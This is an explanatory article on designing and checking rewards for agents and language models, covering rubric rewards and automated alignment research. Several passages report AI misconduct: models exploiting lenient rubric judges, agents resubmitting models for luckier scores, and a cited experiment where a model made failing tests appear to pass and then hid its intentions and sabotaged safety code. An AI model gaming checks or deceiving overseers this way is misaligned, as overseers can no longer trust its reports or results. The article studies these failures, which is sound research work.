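Watching the trained agent reveals problems that aren't obvious from the code, such as a humanoid robot that flails its arms or a car that cuts corners, and the viewer doesn't need to know the cause in advance. Watching can also expose problems with the evaluation itself. In the BIRD study, a vision-language model rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. People noticed this when they inspected the clips, and the researchers rendered the videos again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions.

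However, a viewer can't tell from video that a force is 3 kilonewtons, and speed is hard to estimate when a robot moves strangely. Showing measurements next to the video helps. In the Gran Turismo study, the vision-language model agreed with people 63% of the time with only video, 71% with only data from the game, and 74% with both.

Watching also misses rare events. If an agent causes an accident in one of every 1,000 attempts, someone would have to watch about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. In practice, viewers see much less. The races in the Gran Turismo study lasted 10 to 30 minutes, but the model saw at most the first three minutes of each, so it could not detect a fault that appeared only later.

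Having a model watch the agents saves people time but can fail just as the agents improve. In the BIRD study, human completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policies scored low or high. The model's ratings were about as close for low-scoring policies but differed by about 0.42 for high-scoring ones. A search that relies on the model's ratings may have trouble telling its best candidates apart. Some of the disagreement may come from faults in the benchmark score, like those seen in the humanoid tasks.

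### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to write a formula for how good each is. Muslimani and colleagues use such comparisons to check a reward without training a new agent. A person ranks a set of recorded attempts, and a program ranks them by the return each would earn under the reward. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

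σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose a reward gives a car 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this risky driver above the parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. The successful trip, the risky driver, the parked car and the crash form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

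The disagreement shows that the crash penalty is too small. With a penalty of 100, the risky driver's expected return falls to −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. But a driver who crashes in 1% of trips would still have an expected return of 8.9, well above the parked car. If the person finds that risk unacceptable too, the coefficient will reveal the fault only if the comparison includes such a driver.

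The coefficient also treats all pairs as equally important. Twelve attempts form 66 pairs, and a single disagreement lowers the coefficient only to 0.97, even if the disagreement is over whether crashing is acceptable. It therefore helps to look at the individual pairs as well as the coefficient.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, provided that the attempts in each pair begin from the same situations. An engineer can therefore add this kind of guidance to a reward without making it look less aligned.

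In the 2025 study, practitioners who could see the coefficient chose the better reward 93% of the time, compared with 65% without it. Adding a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. They also took about half as long on average, although this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the timings exclude ranking the attempts. The conditions were favourable, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, which also decided which reward was better. The study shows that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but it does not show what happens when the ranking is wrong.

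In the 2026 landing-craft study by Muslimani and colleagues, the agreement score given to the more successful group of practitioners was this same coefficient, calculated from a person's real preferences. Both groups could see which attempt in each pair earned the higher return, so the coefficient only summarized this information, but it still seems to have helped. The group given the coefficient also reported a lower mental workload.

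In the same work, a program adjusted the weights to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. When it used 148 human comparisons, the resulting agents landed on the pad in 70% of tests, about as often as agents whose weights people had tuned using the coefficient. Agents trained with the simulator's standard hand-written reward always landed on the pad. Automatic tuning saves work, but it uses the coefficient to choose the weights, so checking the result requires separate comparisons.

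The Gran Turismo system used a version of the coefficient as its filter, with preferences from the vision-language model instead of from a person. The filter needed about 100 comparisons before it could predict, clearly better than chance, which agents the model would later prefer. Each run collected at most 40, so Ma and colleagues doubt that the filter helped much.

Agreement between rewards also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of a poor reward until it almost perfectly matched a good one on recorded races. The agent trained on the adjusted reward finished in better places but collided more often than expected. The recorded races may not have included enough of the situations the new agent got into.

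### Trying the reward in new environments

A reward can look sound in every environment an engineer has tested and still fail in a new one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test environments contain no lava, so she never thinks to penalise it. If the robot later encounters lava and optimises the reward as written, it may drive straight through.

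They propose treating the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, and only for the environments she had in mind. Let r* be the reward she really intends and r̃ the reward she writes. Their model of the engineer is

P(r̃ given r*) ∝ exp(β V)

V is the value, according to r*, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the test environments. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A larger β assumes a more competent engineer. The robot works backwards from r̃ to calculate how likely each possible r* is. In an environment without lava, rewards that penalise lava, ignore it or favour it all lead to the same behaviour, so the robot should be unsure how the engineer feels about lava but fairly confident that she prefers dirt to grass.

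The robot then chooses the route whose worst case is best. Suppose the target is worth 1 and each dirt cell subtracts 0.1. A short route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and a long route crosses eight dirt cells. The long route is worth 0.2. The short route is worth 0.6 plus the unknown value of lava, which could be −2, 0 or 2. If the robot plans for the average value, which is 0, it crosses the lava. If it plans for the worst case, the short route is worth −1.4, so it takes the long one.

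In simulated tests, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The method worked even without a sensor for lava, as long as the reward was a linear function of the robot's raw observations. It worked much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer what the engineer wanted from behaviour planned on these labels, which are not a linear function of the raw observations.

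The method catches gaps that appear when the environment changes, but it assumes that the reward produced good behaviour in the original tests. If the robot behaved badly in those tests and nobody noticed, the method treats that behaviour as evidence of what people want. Planning for the worst case can also make the robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest having it ask the engineer when it is unsure.

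He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, turn this uncertainty into a way of finding useful tests. Their system looks for an environment in which the current reward might fail and shows it to the designer, who revises the reward. To choose the environment M, it estimates how much the designer's answer would reduce its uncertainty:

gain(M) = H_now − expected H_after

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the system assigns equal probability to two rewards, one that penalises lava and one that ignores it, H is 1 bit. The gain is 0 in an environment without lava, because both rewards lead to the same behaviour there. It is up to 1 bit if the shortest route crosses lava, because the designer's answer can then show which reward is right.

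They tested the method on a simplified driving task in which a car must move into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and obstacles. They report that, in experiments with simulated designers and robotics experts, it found more difficult test scenarios and sped up the design process. The method doesn't require anyone to list forbidden behaviour in advance. But it needs a simulator or another large source of environments, and He and Dragan warn that the robot may still fail if the real world differs greatly from all of them. The designer also has to recognise a failure when the system presents one.

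Both methods predate reward functions written by language models but could also be applied to them. A search keeps a generated reward because the policy trained on it scored well in the training environments. Inverse reward design assumes much the same about an engineer's reward. In both cases, the inference is only as reliable as the judgement that the training behaviour was right.

### People overlook faults too

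Most of these checks depend on a person, and people make mistakes. Engineers have published driving rewards that rank crashing above staying parked, and people also designed the benchmark reward that gave a humanoid credit for hopping backwards. Adding a person may therefore seem only to replace one source of error with another.

The BIRD ratings partly support this objection. On clips that both raters saw, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. When a rater unknowingly saw the same clip twice, the two completion scores matched 84% of the time, but the naturalness scores only 62%. Each of these figures is rough because it comes from at most 24 pairs of ratings. Both raters were researchers on the project, and other people might have agreed less.

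The raters' naturalness scores were usually close despite the lower correlation. They were identical for 53% of the shared clips, compared with 42% for completion, and the average gap was about half a step on the five-point scale for both kinds of score. A correlation measures whether two people put clips in the same order, which is hard when many clips look equally good or bad.

People agreed much more when the behaviour was clearly wrong. On the humanoid tasks, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters gave all 73 with high confidence. Human judgement therefore seems more reliable for rejecting unacceptable behaviour than for choosing between two fairly good policies. A sensible process would have a program rank the candidates and a person decide whether the top one is acceptable.

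Reviewing only the cases where a rater feels unsure would probably not work. People's high-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.19 on average, their medium-confidence ratings by 0.32, and their low-confidence ratings by 0.27. These differences are within the margin of error, but they give no reason to trust medium-confidence ratings more than low-confidence ones.

An imperfect check can still add a lot if it misses different faults from the others. If a program catches 70% of faults and a person independently catches 70%, together they catch 91%. If the person overlooks exactly the faults that the program overlooks, the total stays at 70%. It therefore makes sense to combine force measurements, which detect a painful scratch, with human viewers, who notice that a robot isn't walking. Caution is also warranted when the same language model writes the rewards and judges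 the results, as in some of the BIRD experiments, because it may overlook its own mistakes.

The human effort can be small. In each Gran Turismo run with the full system, the program trained 20 agents during the search, and the person commented on only the best one from each round, or four at most.

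## Step-by-step rewards and grading criteria in training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning also have to choose intermediate goals. The policy is the language model, and its actions are the pieces of text it writes. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with a known one and give a reward of 1 or 0. This reward is sparse when the problems are hard, and a solution with one slip in twenty steps gets no more reward than nonsense. A question about how to treat a patient may have no single correct answer to compare with. Developers have therefore tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. People can write the step labels and the rubrics, but machines can now produce both.

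### Scoring a single step

A process reward model is a neural network trained on steps labelled right or wrong to score each step of a solution. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues hired people to label the steps of mathematical solutions under detailed instructions, and released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that this labelling was good but expensive. Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, needs no human labels for the steps. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer.

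Suppose a solution contains the step "17 × 6 = 112", when the product is 102. If six of eight continuations redo the multiplication and reach the right answer, the step scores 6/8, or 0.75, even though it is wrong. Another version of the method uses only two labels and counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, so it would give this step full marks.

Hard problems also cause the opposite mistake. If a step is correct but each continuation has only a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the step is labeled wrong. If a step is wrong but each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing it, the step is labeled correct 57% of the time. Correct and wrong steps are then equally likely to pass, so the label doesn't help distinguish them.

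The continuations measure how likely the solution is to succeed from this point on. Zhang and colleagues say that a value model should make this prediction, whereas a process reward model should judge the step itself. The prediction could still serve as a potential for reward shaping. If the score was 0.95 before the faulty multiplication and 0.75 after it, the step would lose 0.2 and the repair would regain it. Problems arise when someone uses 0.75 as a grade for the step itself.

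### Labels from continuations, a model and people

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared the sources of labels by training four process reward models of the same size. Two of the models learned from the same 860,000 solutions, labelled using continuations for one model and by a larger language model that judged every step for the other. The third model learned from Math-Shepherd's published data and the fourth from PRM800K.

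In one test, each model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that every step was right. In the other, it had to pick the best of eight solutions and was scored only on whether the final answer was correct. Both columns give averages over several sets of problems.

| Source of labels | Samples | Finding errors (F1) | Correct answer picked from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
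| Continuations, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

F1 combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, and is low if either is low. On the hardest set, Omni-MATH, the model trained on human labels found the first error in 29.8% of flawed solutions and accepted 86.3% of sound ones, for an F1 of 44.3. The model trained on labels from the Qwen team's continuations scored 12.1% and 54.4%, for an F1 of 19.8. It rejected almost half of the sound solutions, as would happen if many correct steps in its training data had been labeled wrong. But on easy school problems, the continuation labels worked best.

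Human labels gave the best results at finding errors with the least data, even though they covered solutions from only one collection of problems. PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, also contains different solutions from the machine-labelled data, so comparing the two doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labelling method. The comparison between labels from the model judge and labels from continuations is more direct because both cover the same solutions.

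The last column almost reverses the order. The differences there are small, and all four models did worse than a majority vote among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time. To explain the reversal, Zhang and colleagues checked correct answers by hand and found that a substantial share rested on faulty reasoning, especially on harder problems. A scorer that detects the faulty reasoning may reject a correct answer and be marked wrong for it. This again shows the weakness of selection measures, since a team that chose its labelling method by final answers would have chosen the one that was bad at judging steps.

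The effect is clearest on solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels identified the error in 3.8% of these cases, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. Several publicly available process reward models had largely reverted to grading answers rather than steps, and gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

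The Qwen team addressed this by keeping a sample only if the continuations and the model judge placed the error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, yet a model trained on the rest found errors as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. A final model built this way reached an F1 of 73.5, well above the model trained on PRM800K, and beat the majority vote by 1.4 points. Machine labels can therefore do better than an existing set of human labels when two methods with different faults check each other. They still depend on known answers, in this case to about 500,000 problems. The experiments tested the models as judges of finished solutions but did not train a policy on their scores.

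### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried training with process reward models, but its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1 lists them among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because labels from models were not good enough and labels from people don't scale. Third, training a policy against a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining the scorer takes extra computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek accepted that such models are useful for ranking finished answers, but for training on reasoning problems it used fixed rules that check the final answer and its format.

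Rewarding only the final answer brings back the problem that step labels were meant to fix, because a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns full marks. By 2026, some researchers were using rubrics to address this. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious steps an answer check would accept, and reports that combining rubrics with answer checks worked better than using either alone. Rubrics avoid the problem of defining a step, since a criterion can refer to any part of an answer. DeepSeek's other two objections still apply, because a grader must decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and the policy can learn to exploit that grader.

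### A rubric as a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained language models on rubrics written by other language models. Each question has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A language model acting as judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that they carry:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. In training, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfalls", mistakes the answer should avoid, had a weight of 0.9.

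One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers, one that does the calculation correctly and recommends the full 780, and another that just recommends 150 and explains why.

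| Criterion, slightly shortened | Weight | Full-dose answer | Short safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps leading to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | In part | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
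| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving the full dose without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. The safe answer earns 2.6/5.3, or 0.49, and the dangerous one 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. But the fourth criterion has two parts, and a lenient judge might accept the calculation alone. The dangerous answer would then earn 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, and training would favour it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies the general problem that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. One way to reduce this problem is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

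Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but a single rating makes it harder to see why an answer scored as it did.

### Rubrics from models and from experts

Automation could save considerable labour here. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. The medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues has about 20,000 questions and 155,000 criteria. Clinicians wrote the roughly 48,000 criteria used in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations.

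The researchers used HealthBench to compare the two kinds of rubric. They trained the same small model with different rewards on about 3,500 of the benchmark's conversations, then tested each version on 1,000 others using the physicians' criteria.

| Training signal | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
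| Rubrics from a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics from a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model was given a good answer to each question. When it wrote rubrics without those answers, the score fell by 3.9 points, and most of the advantage over a simple comparison with a reference answer disappeared. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that comparison, but the table shows a difference of 0.3 points. The model could write the criteria in place of physicians, but good results still depended on someone supplying an answer for every question.

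Other research compares the rubrics themselves instead of the models trained on them. On three test sets, *RubricRAG* (2026) found little overlap in wording between human-written rubrics and those a model wrote without examples, and only moderate agreement in meaning. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks in which a language model operates websites and other software. On three qualities, the generated rubrics scored 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and expert-written ones scored 4.4 to 4.6. The generated rubrics sometimes left out unusual but practical matters, such as how to respond when a website requires proof that the user is human. The paper was evaluating its own method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

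*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar weakness in automatic rubrics, which tend to stress general qualities such as clarity and coherence over the facts a particular task depends on. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the generated pitfalls from the rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. This suggests that mistakes are especially hard to anticipate, perhaps because it takes experience to know which ones a model is likely to make.

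### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of training a model against rubrics for a long time. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using automatically generated rubrics. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three leading models from different companies graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

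Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit, and calculated what share all three outside graders rejected:

| Questions and judge | At the start | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 63% | 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

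Eventually, about two thirds of the newly earned medical credit from the weak judge was undeserved. The true share may be higher, because a criterion counted as undeserved only if all three graders rejected it. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

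The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but of the same kinds. The most common was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. The judges also gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, and for answers that were on topic but didn't make the required point. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both for training and for the main evaluation, so some of its reported gains may reflect the judge's errors.

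A stronger judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. When the three outside graders used the rubric, they preferred the answer from the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

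In the training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being true or avoiding something. This is probably because it's easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the model met more of the criteria for including something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those for being true or avoiding something. Its answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

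Rubrics written by experts have a milder form of the same bias. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight is on criteria that reward the presence of something, so asking physicians to write the criteria would reduce the problem without removing it. The experiment doesn't show by how much, because the researchers did not train a policy on human rubrics. They ran each configuration only once, and the graders that preferred the original answers were language models. The graders' decisions on single criteria agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but nobody compared their overall preferences with those of experts.

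Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how probable the same answers would be without it. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the point where the outside grades peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could use that change to decide when to stop training.

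Other remedies change the rubric or the training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, so the policy faces a changing checklist. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study such remedies under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They give a judge known biases so that they can observe when the policy starts to exploit them.

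### Machines that design the whole training method

Automation can go further than labels and criteria. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced a system that trains language models to correct safety failures "with minimal human intervention". In a later, larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design complete training methods, including the data and the objective. Their work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

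The study covered ten failures, such as deception, inventing facts, and agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small language model for about half an hour, and received a score. It could see the other agents' results before trying again.

The score for each benchmark is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method closes half the gap. The program then takes the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. Results of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08 give 0.27, rather than the ordinary average of 0.36, and a method that brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. Using the geometric mean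 makes it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to others.

People chose the failures and validated the benchmarks, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each. Most of the other checking was automatic. One Claude model read the code of every method and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's written description. The agents never saw the test questions, and each failure had another benchmark they didn't know about. The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

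After the runs, a monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The check on general ability was fairly loose. It rejected a method only if the loss was statistically clear, which at these sample sizes meant a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods made the small model worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was statistically clear, but it is unlikely that all ten happened by chance. The agents had no incentive to avoid losses that the check allowed.

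### The comparison with 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The team implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks. The best automatic method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automatic method closed 85% of the gap and the human idea closed 20%.

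The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The geometric mean probably also disadvantaged the human ideas, since an untested idea that misses one benchmark scores zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero.

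The two leading methods against deception both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question. The automatic method adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting everything. The human idea also included examples with true statements for the same reason. Because the two methods started out so similar, some of the difference between 20% and 85% probably comes from details that the agents could adjust after seeing their scores.

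In another test, agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For these problems, the agents apparently didn't need a person to suggest a direction, though they did need the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the measures, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers. That makes the search much cheaper, but the figures leave out the work of selecting and validating the benchmarks.

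### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat from a flawed reward could also misbehave in other ways outside the task it trained on. This differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

Researchers at Anthropic told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making failed tests appear to pass, and then trained it on tasks where these tricks worked (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sometimes hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious requests or sabotaged code for safety research in unrelated tests. When the researchers told the model during training that the tricks were acceptable, it still used them, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

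The experiment shows that cheating can spread. The researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks could work, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary training. The effect of the instructions also suggests that it matters whether the model learns the behaviour as a violation or as part of the task. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model that pads medical answers to satisfy a rubric will go on to sabotage code.

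In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such results as part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking. They propose that a model that exploits its reward may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this habit can carry over to new situations and survive later safety training.

Outside the laboratory, misconduct is hard to trace to a particular reward. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, it could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in its models over time, which it suspects is due to changes in their training environments. Its audits before release had not revealed signs of misbehaviour this severe, so testing a finished model may not reveal what a faulty reward has taught it.
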